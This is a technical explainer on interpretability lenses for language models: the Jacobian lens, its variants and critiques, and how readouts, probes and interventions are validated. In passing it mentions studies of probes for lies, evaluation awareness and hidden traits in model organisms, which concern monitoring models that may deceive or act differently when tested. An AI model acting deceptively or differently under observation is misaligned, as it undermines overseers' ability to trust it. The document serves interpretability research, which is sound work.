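Suppose we change the state at layer ℓ and token position t by a tiny vector δ. The remaining layers carry the change forward, so the final state at position t changes as well. Attention passes some of it on to later positions, and their final states change too. If δ is small enough, the change in the final state at any such position t′ is proportional to it:

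change in h_{L,t′} ≈ K δ, with K = ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

The matrix K is the *Jacobian*. Each of its entries is a rate, such as a rise of 0.3 in final coordinate 7 for each unit added to middle coordinate 12. Backpropagation, which computes such rates when developers train a network, produces the matrix row by row, so nobody has to change the coordinates one at a time.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two kinds of effect. Say that δ points towards the concept of France. In a quiz about capitals, adding δ may make "Paris" more likely a few words later, and in an article about wine it may do the same for "Bordeaux". In almost any text it makes "France" itself a little more likely at some point. Gurnee and colleagues want the last effect, the model's general disposition to put a concept into words, without the particular use that one context makes of it. They therefore average the Jacobian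 over all source positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the text on which developers train models:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

Effects that occur in only a few contexts shrink in the average, while those common to most contexts remain. The last step is the same as in the logit lens:

JLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · LN(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

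*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. At the last layer, both lenses return the model's own output.

Most of the average concerns tokens after the next one, so the result is not a forecast of the next token. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs of a source position and a position at or after it. Only 128 of those pairs match a position with itself, and only these concern the next token. The effect at the same position is usually stronger because the residual stream carries it directly, so its share of the average is larger than 128 in 8,256. Anthropic's *global workspace*, a plain-language summary of the research, describes the target as what the model could talk about if asked, which need not be what it is saying at the moment.

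The J-lens also lacks the tuned lens's learned constant, so it can't correct for what the later layers add regardless of the state. In the toy model whose later layers add (2, −1) on every prompt, changing the middle state by δ changes the final state by δ. The Jacobian is therefore the identity, and the J-lens, like the logit lens, gives "London" where the model outputs "Paris". The J-lens can correct for coordinates that move between layers. In the toy model whose layers swap the two coordinates, the Jacobian is the swap, and the J-lens is right every time.

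### Abstract words in the middle, the next word at the end

The lens's readout depends heavily on layer depth. In roughly the first third of the layers, Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. In a long middle band, the top words often name something that is neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, which they call the "motor" regime, the readout switches to the token the model is about to output.

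Given a prompt to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes only the count. At middle layers, though, the lens's top words include *thoughts*, *consciousness* and *claude*, and the words *halfway* and *done* track how far the count has progressed. On other prompts, the lens shows that the model has detected a bug in some code or inferred a protein's function from its sequence.

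The paper takes the middle band as evidence for a kind of shared working memory. It names this memory after the global workspace, a theory of conscious access in neuroscience, but takes no position on subjective experience. This is a claim about the model, and the paper acknowledges that the J-lens reads such a memory only approximately. The most obvious limit of the lens is that its vocabulary contains only single tokens, while many concepts need several. For example, a model that splits numbers into digits has no token for 22, even if it has an internal direction for that number. The paper describes extensions for longer phrases.

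There is also no unique way to divide a state into the part that the lens reads and the rest. Each token has its own *J-lens vector*, a direction in the residual stream, and the vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has coordinates, so combinations of these vectors could reproduce practically any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a small number of vectors at a time, with positive weights, and call the set of states these combinations can produce the *J-space*. They concede that this limit is somewhat arbitrary.

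### Does a derivative avoid running ahead?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* attributes the Jacobian lens's advantage over the tuned lens to measuring causation rather than correlation. The tuned lens uses a regression, which also picks up associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures what happens when one concept, such as basketball, becomes very slightly more active in the model. According to Nanda, this change is too small to trigger new processing, so the lens detects only what is already there.

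The argument is mostly right, but the averaging matters more than this suggests. Suppose the coordinate for "France", f, is 1 in texts about France and 0 in all others, and a later layer looks up the capital by adding 4 · max(0, f − 0.5) to the coordinate for "Paris", while f stays in the stream. In a text about France, the final state has 1 for "France" and 2 for "Paris", so the model outputs "Paris".

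If one text in a hundred is about France, a straight line fitted to these cases adds 2 to "Paris" for each unit of f. A lens made from that fit shows "Paris" before the lookup happens. The J-lens instead uses the average slope of the lookup, which is 0.04 because the slope is 4 in the text about France and 0 in the other ninety-nine. It gives "France" a score of 1 and "Paris" a score of 0.04, which is a fair description of the middle state. Averaging over unrelated texts nearly removes the lookup, which a Jacobian from the France text alone would include at its full slope of 4.

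So the J-lens can also show a prediction before the model has computed it. If the later layer added 2f with no threshold, the slope would be 2 in every text, and "Paris" would appear as early in the J-lens as in the fitted line.

How often this happens in real models depends on how their states are distributed. According to Stein's lemma, if a function's input is normally distributed, the function's average slope equals the slope of its best-fitting straight line. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use this kind of reasoning to interpret the J-lens as an expectation over future readouts, which they split into predictions of the next few words and a sparse set of concepts. If they are right, the J-lens is close to a linear fit to the present position and all later ones. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*,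 object that transformer states are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The coordinate f in the example is also far from normally distributed, which is why its two slopes differ so much. The J-lens is probably most reliable for concepts that are usually absent, and less reliable for properties that vary a little in every text.

### The comparisons in the paper and the replication on Qwen

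Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses by whether they show an unstated intermediate concept, such as *Japan* in the question about Kyoto's currency. The J-lens did better than the logit lens on these tests, and the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead. They also varied how they computed the J-lens, for instance by holding the attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobians or by averaging over fewer contexts, and their qualitative results stayed the same.

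One of these variants averages only the effect at the present position, and it does only slightly better than the logit lens. Nanda concludes that most of the J-lens's measured gain comes from including later tokens. That makes sense, because "basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Michael Jordan" but a likely word later in the sentence. The result fits less well with the paper's description of the J-lens as a logit lens corrected for changes of coordinates between layers, since the variant makes that correction too. Gurnee and colleagues defend the description by saying that the variant gives visibly better readings than the logit lens at earlier layers. This improvement may not show up in their tests because the intermediate concepts are often still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well.

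Nanda's team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. The replication matters because Anthropic's main results concern its own closed models. The team also found that some tokens, such as the Chinese characters for "what does this mean", became active on ambiguous sentences and seemed to affect how the model processed them. But not every detail carried over. In the original experiments, researchers changed the model's answer by swapping the J-lens vectors of two concepts inside the state. At the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concepts (France for another country, say) worked much better than swapping the final answers. In some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two worked about equally well. This makes it harder to rule out, in those cases, a simpler explanation in which the model adds a general "Frenchness" to a general "capital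 city" instead of taking two steps.

The review is favourable overall. Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming and would choose the J-lens over the logit lens in practice. But Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. The errors should matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an imprecise vector removes only part of the concept and disturbs something else.

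The Jacobian lens also takes little text and compute to build. In Nanda's experience, ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough. Each prompt requires one backward pass for each coordinate of the stream, so a model whose stream is 5,000 numbers wide needs 50,000 backward passes on short texts. Training a tuned lens takes about 50,000 times as much text as those ten prompts contain.

### The failure on GPT-2

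The J-lens did far worse than the logit lens in an independent experiment on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). The experiment used a new implementation of the J-lens, but a simple bug is unlikely to explain the result. Replacing J with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the code's derivatives matched those measured by perturbing the network directly to within about one part in a million.

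The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 at the last two, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, by one place at a rank of about 220.

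The second test scored predictions of the five tokens after the current position, which should have suited the J-lens better. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens was 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens on each of the five. A nat is a unit of log-probability, so the logit lens gave these tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times as much probability. In GPT-2 Medium the gap was smaller, but it grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. It should have shrunk if the J-lens had an advantage in predicting later words.

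The experiment fitted its lens on only 30 sequences of text, while Anthropic used about 1,000, but refitting on 150 sequences changed almost nothing. After the refit, the median ranks in GPT-2 Small were 11,184, 12,717 and 9,493 at the first three layers and still 405 at the ninth. A random ordering of the vocabulary would give about 25,000. Other work also suggests that the J-lens needs little data. Nanda used ten prompts, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, uses 25 for each. In *small models have a global workspace*, an amateur study that used Anthropic's code, a lens fitted on 65 documents gave almost the same results as one fitted on 100.

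The choice of positions to average over seems to matter a good deal more. When the GPT-2 experiment left out the first 16 positions of every sequence, the average rank at early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. This twentyfold improvement suggests that those positions had outweighed the rest, though the J-lens still did worse at every layer.

GPT-2 may be a poor model for testing the J-lens, but its size is probably not the main reason. *small models have a global workspace* tested five models on 90 questions with an unspoken middle step and looked at the questions that each model answered correctly. In the two GPT-2 models, the J-lens showed the middle step in 13 of 22 cases, so it does read something there, but replacing that step with another never changed the answer to match. The same replacement worked in 3 of 8 cases in Qwen3-0.6B,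 11 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and 18 of 37 in the version of Qwen3-1.7B without chat training. Since Qwen3-0.6B is less than twice the size of GPT-2 Medium, the difference probably has more to do with how developers trained models in 2019 and in 2025 than with size. The samples are small, and comparing two model families can't show which part of the training is responsible. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens had less to correct.

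### Is next-token rank a fair test?

Working as intended can make the J-lens score poorly on a next-token test, as in the copying experiment with *seven*. Testing it on the following five tokens is fairer but still imperfect, because those tokens come from one text, whereas the J-lens averages over what a state would lead to in many texts.

Another weakness of the rank test is that a lens can score better by favouring common tokens. An online commenter had objected that the J-lens's output partly reflects how common each token is. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector to every state, and the unembedding converts this vector into a fixed bonus for each token. In the GPT-2 experiment, this bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Both lenses include the normalisation, so both favour common tokens whatever the state contains. Without the bonus, the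 median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The J-lens still did worse at every layer, so frequency doesn't explain the difference between the lenses, though it does explain much of the logit lens's original score at the first layer.

Another variation also shows that a lens can do well on next-token rank while revealing nothing about the prompt. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J and set the others to zero, the J-lens won on this measure at 7 of 11 layers. But the winning lens had only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them commas, spaces and similar filler. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

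These faults do not fully explain the J-lens's poor results on GPT-2. Without the bonus, the right token ranked lower at the first layer than a random ordering would put it, and an informative lens aimed at a slightly different target should not do that badly. The natural conclusion is that the plain J-lens is useless for forecasting GPT-2's next token and that its average is mostly noise in the early layers. The experiment did not test whether unspoken concepts appear in the middle layers, a claim that the replications on Qwen support.

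### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Noise in the early layers could mean that those layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that the lens cannot read the concepts there. Results from the *R-lens*, a modified J-lens, favour the second explanation. The R-lens changes how backpropagation computes the derivatives, following a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, but leaves the model's forward computation unchanged.

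The reason for the change is that a derivative is accurate for tiny changes, but the J-lens multiplies it by the whole state. Take SiLU, a function that many models apply to the numbers inside their layers:

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 2, the function zσ(z) equals 1.76 and its slope is 1.09. Multiplying that slope by z gives 2.18, which is too high. The R-lens treats σ(z) as a constant, so the slope becomes 0.88, and multiplying by z gives the correct value of 1.76. The R-lens makes two similar changes. Where a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the state, an ordinary derivative counts the full effect of each, and the R-lens counts half of each. The R-lens also treats the divisor in the normalisation steps as a constant. An exact derivative includes the fact that a longer vector gets a larger divisor, so lengthening the state has no effect through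 that path, and part of the signal vanishes. These discrepancies can add up over dozens of layers, which would explain why the J-lens is worst at the layers furthest from the output.

The developers of the R-lens tested both lenses with prompts similar to those in Anthropic's paper. Each lens had to rank a word that was implied but not written among its top ten, such as the middle step of a two-step question, the correct spelling of a misspelt word, or *fame* for a passage about someone whom strangers photograph in shops. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures tested. The gain tended to grow with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens first showed *Japan* on the word "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens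 first showed it at layer 14. On "Verona", *Italy* was the R-lens's top word at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000.

Readings this early raise the concern about anticipation again, since "sushi" is strongly associated with "Japan". The developers tested the R-lens on 30 questions by removing its direction for the middle step from the models' states. On nearly all the models, this lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction did. The result shows that the directions affect the models' answers but, as with the ablations of tuned-lens directions, it doesn't show that they are labeled correctly. In a separate comparison, the R-lens named landmark concepts at earlier layers than those where probes trained to tell ten landmarks apart reached 99% accuracy. That threshold is strict, but the gap is still a reason for some caution about the earliest readings.

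The *J++ lens* is meant to address the very noisy derivatives that certain positions contribute, which distort the average, as the first few positions seem to have done in GPT-2. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group the states at each layer into clusters, fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combine the results with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens afterwards, and it still has one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but they call the result preliminary. Some doubt is reasonable because learned weights bring back a little of the fitting that the J-lens had avoided, and deleting odd-looking tokens makes a readout look cleaner whether or not the remaining words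 are right. Yan and colleagues have proposed a different improvement, which they say also makes correct intermediate concepts easier to read.

A common test would help compare the many variants. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many descendants of the logit lens, describes WorkspaceBench as a benchmark for lenses that aim to read a global workspace. It also recommends the benchmark's account of what such a lens should do well. Testing lenses on those tasks is closer to the purpose of the J-lens than testing how well they rank next tokens.

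### What survives the averaging

Better derivatives still leave the question of what an average Jacobian represents. An average need not resemble any of the things that went into it, and Ostrow and colleagues show that in four open models the average Jacobian does differ markedly from the individual ones. They then work out which directions in the state it favours. For a direction v of length one, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

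‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final states. The *lag coherence* ρ_τ(v) is the fraction of that effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and the *context coherence* ρ_c(v) is the fraction of this averaged effect that remains after also averaging over prompts. Both lie between 0 and 1. A document's topic has high lag coherence because its effect is much the same fifty words later, whereas the effect of a word's part of speech changes almost at once. A direction has low context coherence if the model processes it differently depending on the preceding text, as it might after the instruction "today is opposite day".

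Suppose one direction has an average effect of 2 on the model's output. Averaging over positions halves this, and averaging over prompts leaves a tenth of the remainder, so the lens responds to the direction with a strength of 0.1. A second direction has an effect of only 0.5 but acts the same way everywhere, so the lens responds with a strength of 0.5. The lens therefore responds five times as strongly to the second direction, even though the first has four times the influence on the output.

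Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory by measuring the three factors on new text for the directions that the J-lens ranks highest. In all four models, these directions were more coherent than random ones, and each factor fell steadily from the highest-ranked direction to the lowest. The theory also implies that a direction can rank high in the lens while accounting for almost none of the variation in the model's states. This fits Anthropic's finding that most of what a state contains lies outside the J-space.

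Barez and colleagues describe the J-lens as an attempt to show what a model is computing internally. According to Ostrow and colleagues' analysis, it shows the part of that computation whose effects are large, lasting and similar across contexts. Other parts can decide an answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied arithmetic problems in which Llama-3.1-8B either accepted or rejected a value supplied in the prompt, and swapped parts of the model's internal state between accepting and rejecting runs. Swapping the part that J-lens vectors capture left the acceptance rate at about 0.45 to 0.47, whether the experiment used 5 vectors or 200. Swapping everything else reduced the rate to zero, the full effect. The J-lens readout at the same position consisted of words such as *but*, *instead* and *incorrectly*.

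## How can anyone tell whether a readout is accurate?

The best lens depends on the test, because different tests check different claims. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens matches the model's next-token distribution best at every depth, and the J-lens matches it worst through most of the network. When the task is to find an unspoken step in the model's reasoning, the J-lens does best and the tuned lens does worst.

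| Test | What the experimenter compares | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | The readout and the model's final prediction | The model will output this |
| Known step | The readout and a step that the task requires | The state contains this |
| Agreement between methods | Two readouts of the same state | Whatever both methods measure, but weakly if they share assumptions |
| Intervention | The output before and after an edit to the state | The model uses this |

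### Agreement with the output

After the last layer, the logit lens matches the model's output by construction. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a study of chains of thought, includes this match among its checks, finds agreement above 99%, and calls the result a tautology. The check can catch a bug, such as a forgotten normalisation, but it provides no evidence that the lens is accurate at earlier layers.

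Agreement at a middle layer shows how well a lens forecasts the model's output. If a lens's top token at layer 20 matches the model's on 80% of new text, the lens should predict the model's top token about 80% of the time on similar text. But the score also rewards a lens for anticipating the output. In the Kyoto question, a lens that shows *yen* too early scores higher than one that correctly shows *Japan*.

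Some of the score may not depend on the state. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the tuned lens's learned constant made its readouts almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better scores at those layers must therefore come from the constant, which is the same for every prompt and can only reflect which tokens the model tends to output in general. A good baseline would be a table of the tokens that usually follow each token. If a lens can't beat that table, its score is not evidence that it reads anything beyond the current token.

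### Recovering a known step

Testing what a state contains is harder, because there is usually no independent record to check against. Researchers therefore use tasks that require a particular intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". The J-lens shows *spider* at middle layers, which a lens that only predicted the output would not do.

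Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of such prompts, including two-step questions, arithmetic, misspelt words and rhyming couplets. For each prompt they fixed in advance the position to read and the word to look for. A lens recovers the word at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The overall score combines the recovery rates for many values of k, and a lens that always ranks the word first scores 1. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, but it only narrowly beat the logit lens on the two-step questions and on the passages that imply a concept without naming it. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in those passages or in the couplets. In both sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that aims to predict the next token would reveal little about the chosen word.

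If a hit at any layer counts, a lens has many chances to succeed. With k = 10 and the 25 layers that Gurnee and colleagues sample, it can produce up to 250 words. That many random words would almost never include *spider*, but a lens that merely listed words associated with "webs" would often include it.

Arithmetic makes association a less likely explanation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 ranks 21 first, then 42 after roughly another 8% of the model's depth, and 49 only in the final layers. The calculation requires the numbers in that order, and activation patching, which does not rely on the lens, pointed to the same depths. Changing the numbers gives new cases whose right readings are known, which a benchmark such as WorkspaceBench needs. Developers of model organisms know what a readout should find because they train a hidden trait into the model themselves.

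### Agreement between methods

When two methods give the same reading, they support each other only if one could have been wrong while the other was right. The three lenses all end with the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and in the last few layers they all converge on the model's next token, so their agreement there is weak evidence that they are accurate. In the layers just before those, the logit lens and the J-lens increasingly agree, while the tuned lens differs from both. The two that agree should not be counted as independent, because the logit lens is the J-lens with its matrix set to the identity. A method with a different design, such as Patchscopes, makes a better comparison. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens on about three-quarters of reasoning steps.

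Disagreement between methods can be just as hard to interpret. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared the directions in which several methods would edit a state to make the model bring up the same topic. The logit lens and the tuned lens gave very similar directions to each other. So did probes and steering vectors, which were built from the same sentences. The researchers also tested *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite a state as a few active features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders' directions were almost at right angles to those of the lenses, even when both kinds of edit succeeded.

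### Causal basis extraction and stimulus-response alignment

These comparisons don't change the model's internal state, so they can't show that the model uses what a readout displays. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens by changing the state. They first used *causal basis extraction*, which checks whether the directions in the state that affect the lens's output also affect the model's.

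They erase a direction v from a state h by setting the component of h along v to its average over the dataset. The influence of v on the lens is the average change that this makes to the lens's output:

influence(v) = average of KL( lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased) )

An optimiser uses a sample of 131,072 tokens to find the direction with the most influence on the lens's output, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erase each direction from the model's own state at that layer, at every position in the text, run the remaining layers, and measure the change in the model's final output in the same way.

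At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens and a weak one on the model, so the lens was not relying on features that the model does not use, as probes sometimes do. Erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model also depends slightly on information that the lens does not use. The correlation may somewhat overstate how closely the lens matches the model, because states vary much more along some directions than others, and erasing a direction with a large spread would disturb almost anything computed from the state.

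A direction can also affect both the lens and the model, but in different ways. Erasing it might change the lens's prediction from "dog" to "cat" and the model's from "dog" to "the". *Stimulus-response alignment* tests for this. Belrose and colleagues take the part of the state that lies along the ten most influential directions and replace it with the corresponding part from another randomly chosen text, one token position at a time. The *stimulus* is the resulting change in the lens's distribution, and the *response* is the change in the model's. They express both as changes in log-probability and compare them using a cosine similarity that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns higher probability.

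Suppose there are three tokens with equal weight. Relative to the average change, the lens's log-probabilities change by +2 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and −1 for "the", and the model's change by +1, −1 and 0. The similarity is

(2·1 + (−1)·(−1) + (−1)·0) / (√6 · √2) ≈ 0.87

where 1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite one. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity rose towards the later layers, as one would expect with fewer layers left between the lens and the output. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

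However, neither test checks whether the lens correctly labels what a state contains. If an edit replaces "France" with "Japan" in a middle state, the prediction of a lens that has learned to look up capitals changes from *Paris* to *Tokyo*, and so does the model's. The alignment is perfect even though the state contained only the country.

### Does the label predict the new answer?

Gurnee and colleagues' swaps come closer to testing the label. They work out how much of the state lies along the J-lens vectors for *spider* and *ant*, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state alone. If V holds the two vectors and c the two amounts, the edited state is

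h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

For example, if the state has 5 along *spider* and 1 along *ant*, the edited state has 1 along *spider* and 5 along *ant*. The model's answer changes from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. Random damage could also stop the model from answering "8", but the label predicts which answer should replace it. Across 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors worked much less often.

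Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate step before it has computed the answer. If the *ant* vector simply contained some "6" already, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Edits like these need controls, because pushing a state far enough in any direction will change the output. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested edits along Jacobian-lens directions in the model Minerva-7B, on prompts that presuppose something false. Edits along the target direction produced 11 corrections, while edits along a random direction, an unrelated token's direction and the true token's direction produced none. The true-token edits disturbed the output as much as the target edits, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference.

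### Scoring methods by what they can change

Bhalla and colleagues used intervention to score and compare lenses, sparse autoencoders and probes. They treat each method as a way to translate states into interpretable features and back. For the logit lens, the features are the token scores, and a pseudoinverse of the unembedding, which approximately reverses it, turns edited scores into an edited state. To steer the model towards coffee, for example, they raise the score of "coffee" above all the others, let the model continue one of 210 open-ended prompts, and count the edit as a success if the continuation mentions coffee. They tested ten such topics on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3-8B, and compared the methods at equal sizes of edit.

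The logit lens and the tuned lens generally did best. With edits that left the text almost as coherent as usual, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. The probes had sorted their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy, but this did not guarantee that they had found a direction that controls the output. Bhalla and colleagues blame spurious patterns in the probes' training sentences and wrong labels on the autoencoders' features. One feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes responded to beans. No method worked consistently on religion, gendered language and French, and the logit lens could not be used for French at all. Asking the model to talk about a topic balanced success and coherence better than any of the methods.

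However, the test favours the lenses. Raising "coffee" through the unembedding pushes the model towards outputting that word, even if the model doesn't normally represent the topic in that direction. The test then counts how often the word appears. A high score therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the lens is right when it finds *coffee* in an unedited state.

Later work supports this reading. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested 24 pairs of concepts on five models. Steering tended to work better where the logit lens was more accurate at its best layer (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91), so the lens is a good guide to what an edit can change. But information may be readable even where steering fails. The study also trained a small neural network to read the answer from each layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday",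 the network predicted the next item correctly 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens never produced the correct item before layer 18, and steering at the middle layer had no effect. The study concludes that the answer is present early in a nonlinear form. However, the network could have found "Wednesday" in the state and learned from its own training that "Thursday" comes next, so the answer itself may not have been present at layer 5.

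Even a linear probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes fitted by ordinary least squares with probes fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The least-squares probes decoded their target, but editing the state along their directions did not have the intended effect, even in a toy transformer with exhaustive data. When the experimenters used the results of interventions to choose the ridge penalty, the ridge probes were largely faithful and pointed in directions along which the states vary a lot. A likely reason is that, without a penalty, a probe can put huge weights on directions along which the states barely vary, and later layers may hardly respond to those directions.

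### Did the probe do the work itself?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They studied part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, a language model from before GPT-2. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

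A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden-layer probe's extra tenth of a point on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Measuring selectivity can also change the conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0).

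The control task is based on the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after testing a method that gets the labels by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, its selectivity, would rank it as the worst method in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong.

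When random labels are used as a control, they need to preserve any shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The study therefore also shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they had learned more than position.

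The number of shuffles limits how low the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 20 shuffles for each category and notes that even a probe that beats all of them reaches a p-value of only 1/21, or about 0.048. Comparing a probe with random directions takes less computation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scores states along several random directions and takes the best result as the level that a probe has to exceed. Exceeding it shows that the probe's direction is better than an arbitrary one, but doesn't show what the probe is detecting.

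### What does the state add to the text?

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the state encodes the property. Even if it does, the property could still be obvious from the text. The model computes its state from the text, so a probe can pick up a topic, a length or a telltale word that correlates with the label. Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. The baseline uses the same kind of classifier as the probe and the same data splits, but it learns from each prompt's word counts, with rare words given more weight. The study also tries word pairs, short runs of characters and length alone, and compares the probe with the best of these.

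Suppose half of 1,000 new statements are lies. A lie-detecting probe classifies 900 of the statements correctly, and a text-only baseline classifies 880 correctly. The probe's 90% accuracy is 40 points better than guessing, but the baseline gets 38 of those points without using the internal state, which leaves 2 points to credit to the state. The baseline makes 120 errors and the probe makes 100, so reading the state removes 1 − 100/120, or about 17%, of the baseline's errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same ratio with shuffled labels as the baseline.

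Even those 2 points may be noise, depending on how often the probe and the baseline disagree. If the probe alone is right on 70 statements and the baseline alone on 50, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points. If the counts are instead 25 and 5, the difference is still 20 statements, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points, so the advantage is probably real.

The margin measures how much easier the model's processing has made the label to read, compared with one particular way of reading the text. If the wording of these statements reveals which ones are lies, the margin can be small even when the model represents truth well. A better text classifier might also find information that this one missed, so a large margin doesn't show that the information is missing from the text.

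*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. The probe beat the best baseline that used only the prompt by at most 3 points, which was within the variation between data splits. On obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than that baseline.

How accurate a readout seems can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict when a model is prone to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of a word-count classifier, but only 0.033 higher (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141) than that of a predictor fitted to the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its output is. The paper recommends the entropy comparison as the default because it shows whether reading the internal states is worth the effort.

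A stronger test uses text whose surface cues point to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B for the capabilities a query requires. On ordinary queries, the probe scored 94% and the best text-only baseline 86%. On 220 queries with misleading cues, the probe fell to 60% and the best baseline to 39%. The probe's lead grew, so it used information that the baselines missed, but its own large drop suggests that it had relied on surface cues too. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for a text's authorship, adds a baseline that is given only the average input embedding of the text's tokens. Any advantage over that baseline comes from processing in the network's layers.

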